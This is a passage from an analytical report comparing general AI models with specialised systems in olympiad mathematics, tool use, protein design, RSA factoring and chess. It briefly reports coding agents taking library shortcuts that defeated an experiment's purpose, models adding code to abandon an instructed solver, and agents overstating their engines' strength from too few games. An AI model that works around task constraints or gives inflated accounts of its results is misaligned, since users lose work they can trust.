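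*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaProof's search as Monte Carlo tree search adapted from AlphaZero. A neural network suggests tactics, and the program builds a tree with proof states as nodes and tactics as branches. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) adds that AlphaProof has an AlphaZero-style value network. The main change from AlphaZero is an "AND node" for tactics that split the goal. When choosing between tactics, the program needs only one that works, but when a tactic splits the goal into even and odd cases, it has to prove both. An AND node resembles the opponent's turn in chess, where a plan has to work against every reply. When the search ends, the program can use a complete proof if it has found one, or apply the tactic it tried most often and continue from there.

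Two further ideas made AlphaProof strong. DeepMind automatically translated large numbers of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean for the system to practise on. AlphaProof can also keep learning during the test by adapting its network to the problem it is trying to solve, though this takes time. According to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, the 2024 IMO problems had to be converted to Lean, and AlphaProof solved one within minutes but needed up to three days for others.

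A year later, general models reached gold-medal scores at the IMO with proofs written in ordinary prose. An experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems for 35 points. Scientific American reports that it worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and that three former medallists graded its proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that Google's Gemini Deep Think got the same score, which the IMO certified. Google DeepMind (2025) described its approach as based purely on natural language, but said it would continue work on AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry.

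Formal systems improved that year too. *Aristotle* (2025) presents a system that combines informal reasoning with proof search in Lean and reached gold level on the 2025 problems. General models had therefore caught up with the specialised approach without clearly passing it, though they had removed the need for anyone to restate the problems in Lean.

In July 2026, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the maths Olympiad, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei announced a perfect score in the same week. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

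### How specialised the 2026 systems were

Headlines about Xiaohongshu's model left out that the perfect score belongs to a branch of the model inside a purpose-built harness, which generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them (van Weelie, 2026, *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*). The model that the company released in August is a different version without that harness. Less is known about Huawei's entry, which a brief summary, Daily News' *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, describes as an agent built on the company's openPangu 2.0 Pro model.

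*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's official entry in detail. The system used a general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, and two versions of it with extra training on proofs. All three wrote in plain language and had no tools. In the first round they produced 384 attempts at each problem, using eight prompts that suggested different strategies, such as looking for counterexamples. The two specialised versions then judged every proof 16 times. If all 16 judgements were favourable, the system accepted the proof. Otherwise it took up to 16 of the best proofs, added the judges' criticisms and asked for 192 revisions, for at most eight rounds.

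This elaborate system scored 30, one point above the gold-medal line. It used about 2.3 billion tokens, though it had found all six of its submitted proofs after 707 million.

Anthropic scored higher with a much simpler setup. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test on the same problems with no harness and no tools, only an instruction to give a rigorous proof and a limit of 256,000 tokens. The company sampled four solutions to each problem, and a panel of three other models judged all 24 correct. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each full marks. The 24 solutions could have used at most about 6 million tokens, plus those from an attempt that ran over the limit and had to be repeated. Tokens from different models don't cost the same, but the difference in token use is enormous.

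*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) compares harnesses more directly, by running several models on the 2026 problems both in their makers' own coding agents and in AutoFyn, a harness for long tasks. Switching to AutoFyn raised the weaker GLM 5.2's score from 20.7 points to 32.0, but raised that of OpenAI's stronger GPT-5.6 Sol by only 2.0. Some of that difference is a ceiling effect, because a model already near the maximum of 42 has little left to gain. Switching didn't help the less advanced models with Problem 3, which none of their 18 runs solved in any harness.

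The perfect scores came from general models, in some cases with extensive specialised, hand-built systems around them. By the summer of 2026 the best general models no longer needed those systems, which had mainly helped weaker models approach a level that stronger ones reached without them.

### General reasoning or search in text

A sceptic can accept all these scores and still doubt that generality won, because NVIDIA's olympiad system is a search program by any ordinary definition. It generates whole proofs, scores them with a language model, keeps the best and expands them, much as a chess program does with positions. The system's own judges overestimated its total at about 32, because they credited proofs of Problems 3 and 6 that earned only one point each from the official graders. A separate panel of models made the same mistake. AlphaProof's Lean checker, by contrast, would have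 rejected any proof with a gap in it.

The description fits Claude Opus 5 less well. No outside program compared its proofs or chose among them, so any search happened in the model's own reasoning. That reasoning could be called search in text only in the loose sense that a model's notes on a chess position could.

The way reasoning models are trained raises a more serious doubt about whether they are general. They get much of their skill from tasks where a computer can score the answer. In one stage of NVIDIA's training for programming contests, for example, the model earns a reward of 1 if its program gets full credit and 0 otherwise. A model that has practised on huge numbers of such problems might reasonably count as a specialist in them, even though it can also hold a conversation.

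In one study, specialised training made up for a large difference in model size, but a better general model still scored higher. Ficek and colleagues trained a small general model on contest programming, which raised its single-attempt score on the 2025 informatics problems from 130 to 291. It then beat a model without that training that had 18 times as many active parameters (the parts of the network in use for any one token). But GLM 5.2, which the researchers had not specialised, scored 396 on the same test. It also beat the large NVIDIA model that had trained on GLM 5.2's worked answers.

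When OpenAI announced its 2025 olympiad result, its researcher Noam Brown said that the company had not trained the model specifically for olympiad problems, and his colleague Sébastien Bubeck called it "a next-word prediction machine" with no tools, in posts that Willison collected. Brown also said that OpenAI had declined the IMO's invitation to a version of the contest in Lean because it was working on general reasoning in natural language. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that the company describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model.

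Outsiders could not test this in 2025, because OpenAI had not released the model. Claude Opus 5 is better evidence because it is a commercial product that also does software engineering and office work, and Anthropic says its knowledge ends in May 2026, two months before the olympiad. But Anthropic doesn't disclose how much olympiad-style mathematics the model was trained on, so outsiders can't tell how much of its skill came from broad training and how much from practice on similar problems.

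A defender of Sutton can agree that these models search, since the essay lists search as a general method. This reply is fair, but it makes the view hard to refute, because almost any winning AI system confirms the essay if search and learning both count. Only human knowledge that stays useful as computation grows could count against it, and exact rules may be such knowledge. Sutton objects to building in "how we think we think". The rules of chess are not a theory of how people think, and more computation does not make them obsolete. The essay therefore gives little reason to expect a decline in narrow systems that combine exact rules with large-scale search, such as Stockfish. It is a much better argument against hand-tuned evaluation functions and submission strategies.

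### What the view predicts

If general training overtakes specialised design, a given harness should add less to each new generation of models. To test this, researchers will need problems on which the best models don't already get full marks, which the IMO no longer provides. The parts of a harness that remain useful should mostly be ways to use more computation, such as making more attempts or running more rounds of testing. Expert advice about how to solve the problems should be the first part to stop helping.

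Narrow systems should lose their lead soonest where it rests on human knowledge of how to solve the problem. The lead should last longer where it rests on search or self-play at scale, and should shrink only when someone uses comparable computation to train a general model in that domain. The stronger version of the view, which needs the extra premise about breadth, predicts that general models will improve even in domains where they have had little practice, including work that no program can score, such as drafting a board paper. Progress confined to mathematics, code and other checkable tasks would suggest that the models have a collection of separate skills, each learned through practice.

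The clearest evidence against this view would be a hand-designed component that kept its full value as models improved, in a test that held computation equal. NVIDIA's contest loop is a possible example. Between the first round and the fifth, it added 108 points to the small model's score on the 2025 informatics problems and 158 to the large model's. If stronger models needed such help less, one would expect the large model to have gained less. However, the loop contains little knowledge of programming and mainly gives the model more attempts and feedback on them, so Sutton might well count it as a general method.

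The view that general training overtakes specialised design does not include a timescale. In programming contests, o3 overtook o1-ioi in less than a year. In olympiad mathematics, a model with no tools achieved a perfect score two years after AlphaProof's silver. In chess, general models still lose to engines almost 30 years after Kasparov's defeat. A forecaster who accepts Sutton's argument still has to judge how much computation anyone will put into each domain.

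## The case for comparing general models with their tools included

A third view is that general models should often be compared with their tools included, because anyone who deploys a general model can also give it a narrow system to use. The cases for specialised search and for general training both treat the two as rivals. But a company that needs delivery routes has little reason to care whether a language model could beat a planner if the model can supply good routes by passing the job to one.

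Testing a planner alone is also artificial, because it can't read an email about late parcels or explain its plan to the drivers. A fairer test would compare a general model with a person and give both the same solver.

A general model can use narrow systems in three ways. It can call an existing tool, for example by downloading Stockfish and using it to choose a move. It can translate a problem into a solver's formal language and have the solver do the search. Or it can write a new narrow system, such as its own chess engine. The first two require access to a suitable tool, and translation also requires a correct specification. Writing a new system requires only a programming language and computing time, so an operator who cuts off a model's internet access stops it from downloading Stockfish but not from writing a weaker engine.

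### Writing: 34 chess engines

*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) examines how well agents write narrow systems. It studies 34 chess engines that two commercial agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, built between February and April 2026. The engines cover 17 main programming languages, including Java, Rust, COBOL, TeX (a typesetting language) and Brainfuck (a deliberately awkward language with eight commands). The agents built 29 engines from scratch under the same rules. The other five were special cases, such as translations of a finished Java engine into Rust and COBOL.

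One of the researchers wrote all the prompts. The opening request usually named a language and asked for a measure of playing strength, but suggested no chess techniques. The researcher then installed missing software, passed on error messages, made general requests such as "improve the Elo", and decided when to stop. The median engine took 14 prompts, and an audit of 374 follow-up prompts found none that named a chess technique for the agent to use. The agents chose alpha-beta search and other standard methods themselves.

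Chess has an exact test, called perft, of whether a program generates legal moves correctly. The program counts every legal sequence of moves up to a fixed length and compares the totals with published figures. From the starting position there are 20 sequences of one move, 400 of two and 8,902 of three. If an engine left out en passant captures, its count would first be wrong at five moves. The agents included a perft test with 26 of the 34 engines, and they typically ran one within the first two prompts.

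An engine can pass perft and still play badly, so Acher and Jézéquel measured strength separately, in games against five opponents with known ratings. To rate the weaker engines, they also had them play each other. All the ratings are on one scale.

| Language of the engine | Agent's own estimate | Independent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 2212 | 2096 ± 132 |
| Rust | 1879 | 1989 ± 105 |
| C++ | 2087 | 1709 ± 111 |
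| Python | 1800 | 1616 ± 55 |
| x86-64 assembly | 2481 | 1403 ± 196 |
| COBOL | 1600–1700 | 1365 ± 80 |
| SQL | 900–1020 | 523 ± 297 |

The table shows one engine per language. The Java engine is the strongest of all 34 and plays like a good club player, while a second Java engine reached only 1509. Seven engines have no independent rating, some because they were too slow for a tournament clock and others because they lacked the standard interface for playing other programs. Speed strongly affected the ratings. When Codex translated the best Java engine into Rust, it scored 1922, but the COBOL version of the same design scored 1404.

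Even the best of these engines is far weaker than Stockfish, so an agent whose only goal was winning would do better to download Stockfish. But an engine with correct move generation avoids the illegal moves that leading general models still sometimes make when they play unaided.

The agents were much worse at measuring strength than at testing moves. They typically played only 10 to 30 games against each opponent, which leaves a standard error of about 300 points. They also played very fast games and relied on a Stockfish setting that is meant to play at 2400 but played at about 2050 on the researchers' computer. The agents used these estimates to decide which changes to keep and when to stop, so some stopped too early. In one retry, the researchers gave an agent two opponents with reliable ratings and restarted it on a C engine it had already finished. The engine's rating rose from 1415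 to 1798 for about $30. This was a single run, and the agent received up to 30 more prompts, so the extra work may account for part of the gain.

Two agents took a shortcut by using chess libraries. Asked for a chess engine in CSS, a language for styling web pages, Codex imported a Python library to handle the rules and used CSS only to draw the board. In a Rust engine, it took the rules and move generation from a library and wrote only the search and evaluation. Both shortcuts defeated the purpose of the experiment, but a customer who wanted a working engine might well have preferred them.

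### Translating: the heuristic trap

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared having a model translate a problem for a solver with having it write the search itself. They tested three general models on 100 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling, packing and routing. For each problem, each model had to write a program, which then had to solve many instances of the problem. In the first condition, the model wrote the whole search in Python. In the second, it wrote Python code that described the problem to CP-SAT, a constraint solver from Google that takes a list of variables, conditions and possibly a quantity to minimise, and then does the search. In the third, the model described the problem in MiniZinc, a language made for this purpose, and CP-SAT again did the search.

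The table gives the percentage of instances that each model's programs solved correctly within 256 seconds. The figures in brackets are the percentages of returned answers that were correct.

| What the model wrote | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own search in Python | 29% (61%) | 63% (81%) | 61% (86%) |
| A description for CP-SAT in Python | 44% (84%) | 70% (89%) | 72% (88%) |
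| A description for CP-SAT in MiniZinc | 30% (89%) | 52% (92%) | 54% (93%) |

All three models did best when they described the problem in Python and left the search to CP-SAT. With MiniZinc they returned fewer answers, but a larger share of those were right. The solver was the same in both cases, so the results probably differed because the models were trained on much more Python than MiniZinc.

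Wang and colleagues also ran every condition with a prompt that asked for an efficient search. The model often then made a working program worse by adding shortcuts it had not proved valid, which they call a "heuristic trap".

In one of the problems, a bus company has a list of possible shifts and wants to cover all its work with as few of them as possible. The input includes a lower bound, a number of shifts that no solution can go below. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.3-Codex told the solver to minimise the number of shifts, starting from that bound. With the efficiency prompt, it assumed that the bound was the answer and asked the solver for any selection of exactly that many shifts.

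Suppose the bound is 7 and the true minimum is 8. The plain program finds the solution with 8 shifts, while the "efficient" one looks for a solution with 7, which doesn't exist. The solver worked properly, but the model had misstated the problem, and the share of this problem's instances solved correctly fell from 75% to 8%.

Such collapses were uncommon. For the two stronger models, the efficiency prompt changed overall correctness by less than 4 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 7 points when it used CP-SAT through Python. Median speed-ups were also small, at 3% to 12%, though some shortcuts helped a lot. When the task was to move a knight around the whole board and back to its starting square, GPT-5.3-Codex used an old rule of thumb to find a tour and passed it to the solver, which raised the success rate from 7% to 57%.

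The advice in the paper's title therefore fits a model that can't test its shortcuts. The models had up to four rounds to fix their programs, but the feedback covered only crashes, badly formatted output and slow run times, not wrong answers. An agent that compared its fast program with a slow, exhaustive one on small cases, as o3 did in programming contests, could have caught the bus-shift mistake.

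### Calling and adapting: proteins and RSA numbers

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's general models could design proteins using reasoning and code. One laboratory experiment tested small proteins meant to bind to a chosen target protein, as some drugs do. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the work was divided:

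1. GPT-6.2 designed three-dimensional shapes to fit each target. For one target, it first proposed how the two proteins might touch, then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes.
2. Specialised models supplied amino-acid sequences, the chains of building blocks that should fold into those shapes.
3. Specialised models also screened the candidates to decide which ones the laboratory would test.

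Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, including at least one for each of the five targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported a success rate of 19%. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only rough.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the success came from GPT-6.2's shapes. To find out, researchers would need to give the same specialised models shapes from another source for the same five targets. A second experiment tested GPT-6 on sequences, the step that specialised models had handled in the first. Of 182 redesigned sequences for nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, 128 bound (70%). This was probably an easier task, because the designs started from existing nanobodies.

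The RSA records of September 2026 show more clearly what the general model added. RSA encryption is secure only while nobody can find the two large prime numbers whose product is the public key, and researchers measure progress in factoring on a published list of challenge numbers. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September. The previous record, set in 2020, was 829 bits. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (kjfriedo) reports that Lu works at the AI company Cognition and had help from AI agents and GPUs, the chips that also run most AI models.

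It fell again 16 days later, when Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published both factors of an 896-bit number, which anyone can check by multiplying them. Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computation, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. That is equivalent to running roughly 1,100 GPUs for ten days.

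The underlying method, the general number field sieve, is decades old. It looks for two square numbers whose difference is a multiple of the number to be factored. For example, 91 = 10² − 3² = (10 − 3) × (10 + 3) = 7 × 13. For an 896-bit number, finding suitable squares takes an enormous amount of computation, but many machines can share most of it. Mathematicians developed the method and earlier programmers wrote the software, which Claude helped adapt to run on GPUs. Weis chose the target and used GPUs that would otherwise have been idle. The monitoring page *Is RSA broken?* describes the year's records as "faster engineering, not a math break". Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, adds that ordinary computers still cannot factor the 2048-bit numbers.

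### Who deserves the credit

A sceptic can object that the credit for these successes belongs to the tools or to the people who made them. A model that downloads Stockfish hasn't learned to play chess, and Claude didn't invent the number field sieve.

The objection applies even to the engines that agents wrote from scratch, because the new code implemented other people's ideas. Acher and Jézéquel looked for copied code and classified 27 of the 29 main engines as original. But 11 engines skip captures that can't gain enough material, using a margin of 9 to 9.5 pawns, which matches the value in a public chess-programming wiki.

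Whether to count a model's tools depends on the question. Someone who needs to know whether an 896-bit key is safe should count Claude and the factoring software together, regardless of who invented the method. The same goes for a company that wants a good rota. But someone who asks whether a model understands chess, or how it would handle a problem for which no tool exists, should leave out tools such as Stockfish.

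We can also separate the contributions, at least roughly, by changing the model while keeping the tool the same. Wang and colleagues gave two models the same Python interface to the CP-SAT solver, and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 44% of the instances while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 72%, a difference the solver can't explain. The RSA records lack such a comparison, because nobody has reported how long a skilled programmer would have needed to adapt the software without Claude. Two records in 16 days, after six years without one, suggest that agents made the work much easier, but people might have done it earlier if they had cared enough about the result.

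### Where the combination fails

A model may not notice that a tool applies. Asked for a hospital rota, it might write one out in text without considering a constraint solver, and break a rule about rest periods. The experiments with CP-SAT don't measure how often this happens, because the prompts told the models which tool to use. Even then, Wang and colleagues had to forbid the models from abandoning CP-SAT. Without that rule, the models added code that switched from CP-SAT to their own search on hard instances.

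A model can also give the solver the wrong problem. When the three models used CP-SAT through Python with the plain prompt, 837 of their answers were impossible under the reference version of the problem. Wang and colleagues examined the 12 problems responsible for 750 of these and traced every case to the translation. The most common cause, at 38%, was a condition the model left out, usually from a long description. Another 36% came from output formats that were unclear about, for example, how to record an unmatched patient in a kidney exchange, so some of those answers may have been correct apart from their format.

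In other cases, the model substituted a familiar problem for the one it was given. The Travelling Purchaser problem is to find the cheapest way to buy a list of goods in different towns, and the buyer may skip towns. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both required the buyer to visit every town, as in the better-known travelling salesman problem, and a solver does not flag such mistakes.

Finally, a model can misread what a tool returns. The chess agents did this when they treated the results of a few fast games as precise ratings. A solver's output is also easy to misread. If the solver finds no solution with 7 bus shifts, a model might tell the company that nobody can cover the work, when an eighth shift would be enough.

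## Board games: can training replace search?

Narrow systems have their clearest lead over general models in chess. The best chess programs combine a learned evaluation of positions with search. A general model that can't call an engine has only its training and whatever looking ahead it can do in its written reasoning. Whether it can catch up therefore depends largely on how far training can substitute for search.

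### The record of general models

When people first played ChatGPT against the chess engine Stockfish, soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, it made elementary blunders and illegal moves (The Spectator, *LLM chess*). Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, tested more than 50 later models, first against an opponent that chose its moves at random. Before each move, the model could ask for the board or a list of legal moves, and it forfeited the game if it repeatedly failed to give a valid reply. Models without reasoning training won 0.7% of their games on average and forfeited 72%. Reasoning models won 45%. Only OpenAI's o3, at medium effort, won all 30 of its games.

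The strongest models then played Dragon 1, an engine with adjustable skill. Its weakest setting corresponds to a rating of about 250 on the website chess.com. On that scale, o3 at low effort was rated 758, slightly above average and far below a human master.

On Kaggle Game Arena, a platform that Google DeepMind and Kaggle launched in 2025, general models play one another. OpenAI's o3 won the platform's first chess exhibition, and by February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top ratings, according to Kelly (2026), *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. Because the models play only other models, these ratings don't show how far the models are behind chess engines.

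Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 new positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. A program played games with a weakened Stockfish, picked out positions where the weakened engine had missed the best move, and dropped those where the answer was an obvious capture. When the benchmark came out in December 2025, no frontier model had reached 40%. Epoch AI also gave 20 puzzles each to five people with ratings from 1700 to 2400. The best two scored 75%, and the others scored between 40% and 50%. With so few puzzles, a score of 75% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

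Version 2, from October 2026, added no new chess questions but fixed a problem with the test. An audit had found that several Claude configurations often ran out of tokens before giving an answer. The new version prompts a model to continue if its response is cut off, and to give a move immediately if it uses up its budget of a million tokens.

Two sources from autumn 2026 rate newer models. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) estimate ratings of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol, for comparison with their own chess model, QUEEN. The other source, chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, is a small independent leaderboard that had these figures in mid-November.

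| Model and effort setting | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | November 2025 | 1963 | 1813–2112 | 51 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
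| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | October 2026 | 2124 | 1845–2403 | 6 | 100.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |

The leaderboard had no entry for GPT-6.2 Astra. Most of the intervals are wide, so the order of the top few models could easily change. The two sources give Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly the same rating but differ by almost 500 points on GPT-5.6 Sol. A difference between the rating scales would have shifted both models' ratings in the same direction, so how each test prompted or ran the models probably matters a lot.

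The models have clearly improved, though. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reported in July that none of 13 models could beat Maia-1100, a network that imitates human amateurs. Maia-1100 is rated 1628 on the leaderboard, so Gemini 4 Carbon should now score about 97% against it.

Strength at chess doesn't follow general ability closely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but the model plays chess like a good club player. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model that names a move without any reasoning, is rated 1643 on the leaderboard, above GPT-5.6 Sol. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest this is partly because developers rarely emphasise chess records in training, though such records are abundant.

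### The size of Stockfish's lead

Stockfish's rating depends on the list. CCRL, a group that tests chess engines, rated it 3652 in April 2026. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the January 2026 version at 3553, 3627 and 3665 under three time controls. Stockfish 18 is rated 4103 on CCRL's list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions (CCRL, 2026). The ratings also depend on hardware, and CCRL adjusts its thinking times to match one reference processor (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*).

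Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 2243 and Stockfish's 3652 can't be directly compared because they come from different rating pools, and the same program can get very different ratings against different opponents. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a chess network was rated 2895 against people on Lichess but only 2299 against other programs. It also reports a Lichess rating of 2940 for Stockfish 16 against programs, while Computer Chess Index rates that version above 3500 at every time control.

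Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the difference between their network's ratings against people and against programs. People tend to resign hopeless positions, while programs play on and give the network a chance to spoil its win. People and programs also rarely play each other on Lichess, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Finally, programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

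Ratings are safer to compare within one pool. In tests against Lichess programs, Stockfish 16 was rated 1,185 points above GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which should therefore score about one point in 900 games against it. Today's models would do better, but still badly. On chessbenchllm, the engine Eubos, whose rating is fixed at 2357, had won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other, though many of its opponents may have been weak models.

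Human players offer another rough comparison between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Stockfish. Bhaskar and colleagues put the median grandmaster at 2730 in Lichess blitz, 529 points above their estimate for Gemini. If the two ratings are on the same scale, the grandmaster should score about 95 points in 100 games against Gemini. Stockfish is far stronger than any grandmaster.

The gap between general models and Stockfish is narrowing, but unevenly. On chessbenchllm's list, the top rating for a general model rose 600 points between September 2023 (GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct) and November 2026 (Gemini 4 Carbon). Stockfish gained 20 to 44 points between June 2023 and January 2026, according to Computer Chess Index. But most of the general models' gain had come by February 2026, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the 65 points since then are well within the margin of error.

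### Illegal moves, poor judgement and short lookahead

A model can lose at chess because it loses track of the board, misjudges positions, or doesn't look far enough ahead. These faults are hard to tell apart in an ordinary game. For example, Kolasani and colleagues found that o4-mini at medium effort blundered on 4.2% of its moves, or one or two moves in a 40-move game. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. The blunder rate doesn't show which of these faults was responsible.

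Dionisopoulos and colleagues test a model's knowledge of the board by naming a piece and asking for all its legal moves. They score the answer by dividing the number of correct moves it contains by the number of distinct moves that appear in either the answer or the true list. If a knight has four legal moves and the model gives three of them plus an illegal one, it scores 3/5.

Kolasani and colleagues instead remove most of the difficulty by supplying the legal moves on request. This didn't make o3 a strong player. At low effort, it never forfeited a game against the random opponent, but it rated 758 against the engine. Illegal moves also no longer seem to explain much of the difference between models on the leaderboard. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both at high effort, each made a legal move on the first attempt 99.7% of the time, but their ratings were 1148 and 2178.

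Even at Claude Fable 5.2's legal-move rate of 98.2%, about half of all 40-move games would include at least one illegal attempt. A legal move can also rest on a mistaken picture of the board, especially when the model is thinking several moves ahead. Bhaskar and colleagues wrote training questions that separate this problem from poor judgement. One asks which pieces will stand on the fourth rank after a bishop moves to h4. A model that can list the pieces on the current board but not on the later one has trouble updating positions.

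Dionisopoulos and colleagues test judgement by giving a model five moves and asking for the best or the worst. The model doesn't have to find the moves itself, but it may still look ahead before choosing. Ruoss and colleagues used a stricter test, which allows no lookahead and compares their network's immediate estimates with an engine's.

The cleanest test of lookahead keeps the judgement fixed and changes only the amount of search. This is easy with AlphaZero, because the same network can run with or without search. With a general model, the nearest equivalent is to change how long it reasons. Gemini 3 Pro's leaderboard rating was 623 at medium effort and 1963 at high effort. But its share of legal moves also rose, from 95.2% to 99.7%, so the extra reasoning helped it keep track of the board and perhaps also look further ahead.

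### A transformer that plays without search

Ruoss and colleagues tested whether a network could learn the results of Stockfish's search well enough to play without searching. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

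They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. Their largest version had 270 million parameters, which is tiny compared with general models. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

The researchers also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design. Some versions used search, and others used only their value network, which scores the position after each legal move. All the ratings below come from that tournament.

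| Player | Search during the game | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value network | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value network | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for training | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
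| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The transformer did very well for a system that doesn't consider its opponent's replies. It solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, even though a puzzle counted as solved only if every move in the sequence was right. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. It did less well in full games, where its Elo rating was 171 points below AlphaZero's and 412 below that of the Stockfish version it was trained to imitate. At that rating gap, it should score about 9 points in 100 games against Stockfish.

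Leela's results show most clearly that training can make up for an older program's search but doesn't make search redundant. Without search, Leela's network was only 52 points weaker than AlphaZero with search, so better training had replaced nearly all of the older program's lookahead. But the same training also makes a program that searches stronger, and adding 400 simulations to Leela's network gained another 440 points.

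Playing without search also caused a weakness in winning positions. Stockfish's estimates gave every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, however long it took, so the transformer couldn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. It might switch from one plan to another, and sometimes it failed to win at all. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all had predicted chances of winning above 99%, which means their "searchless" player had some help from a search engine in finishing won games.

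The training itself depended on search, because Stockfish searched to produce the 15.3 billion estimates. AlphaZero and Leela learn from their own searches. In all three cases, much of the search happens before the game, and training stores the results in the network. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a network trained to copy Stockfish is unlikely to play much better than Stockfish.

"Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers" leaves open whether a larger network would close the remaining gap to Stockfish. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo points in the tournament, but doubling the size from there added only 40. Other networks have since improved, and Bhaskar and colleagues describe a recent Leela network with 240 million parameters as near-superhuman without search.

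### Adding search to a trained transformer

Schultz and colleagues added search back to a trained model. Their main transformer has 2.7 billion parameters and learned chess and three other games from text records. Given a position, it lists moves with an estimated chance of winning for each.

For each move, the model assigns probabilities to 64 bands of winning chances, from certain loss to certain win. The spread of these probabilities shows where looking ahead would help. In one position, the model gives a quiet rook move a 40–45% chance of winning, with little uncertainty. For a bishop sacrifice, which Stockfish rates as the best move, it gives substantial probability to bad, equal and good outcomes. The probabilities reflect the risk, but the model would have to look a few moves ahead to determine whether the sacrifice works.

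The model reached grandmaster level with an external search that considered roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. AlphaZero used about 10,000 simulations, and traditional engines examine up to millions of positions. The model's good judgement therefore greatly reduced the search it needed, but searching still made it substantially stronger.

In the internal version, the model writes out the search tree itself. Schultz and colleagues trained it on trees with two to five candidate moves at each point, using Stockfish's evaluations. In one example, the model initially selected a move to d6, but after writing out a tree one level deep with three candidates, it found the only winning move, a capture on g6. Larger trees steadily improved its play.

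This suggests that a language model can learn to search in text, but this model had trained only on games. Dionisopoulos and colleagues tried something similar with a small general model, training it on ordinary English descriptions of alpha-beta pruning, which hurt its performance. They think the descriptions contained too much repetitive wording and too few useful moves and evaluations. Schultz and colleagues used a compact notation instead, which may be why their method worked.

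### The exchange rate in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace. It used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are simple, and a larger board makes the game harder.

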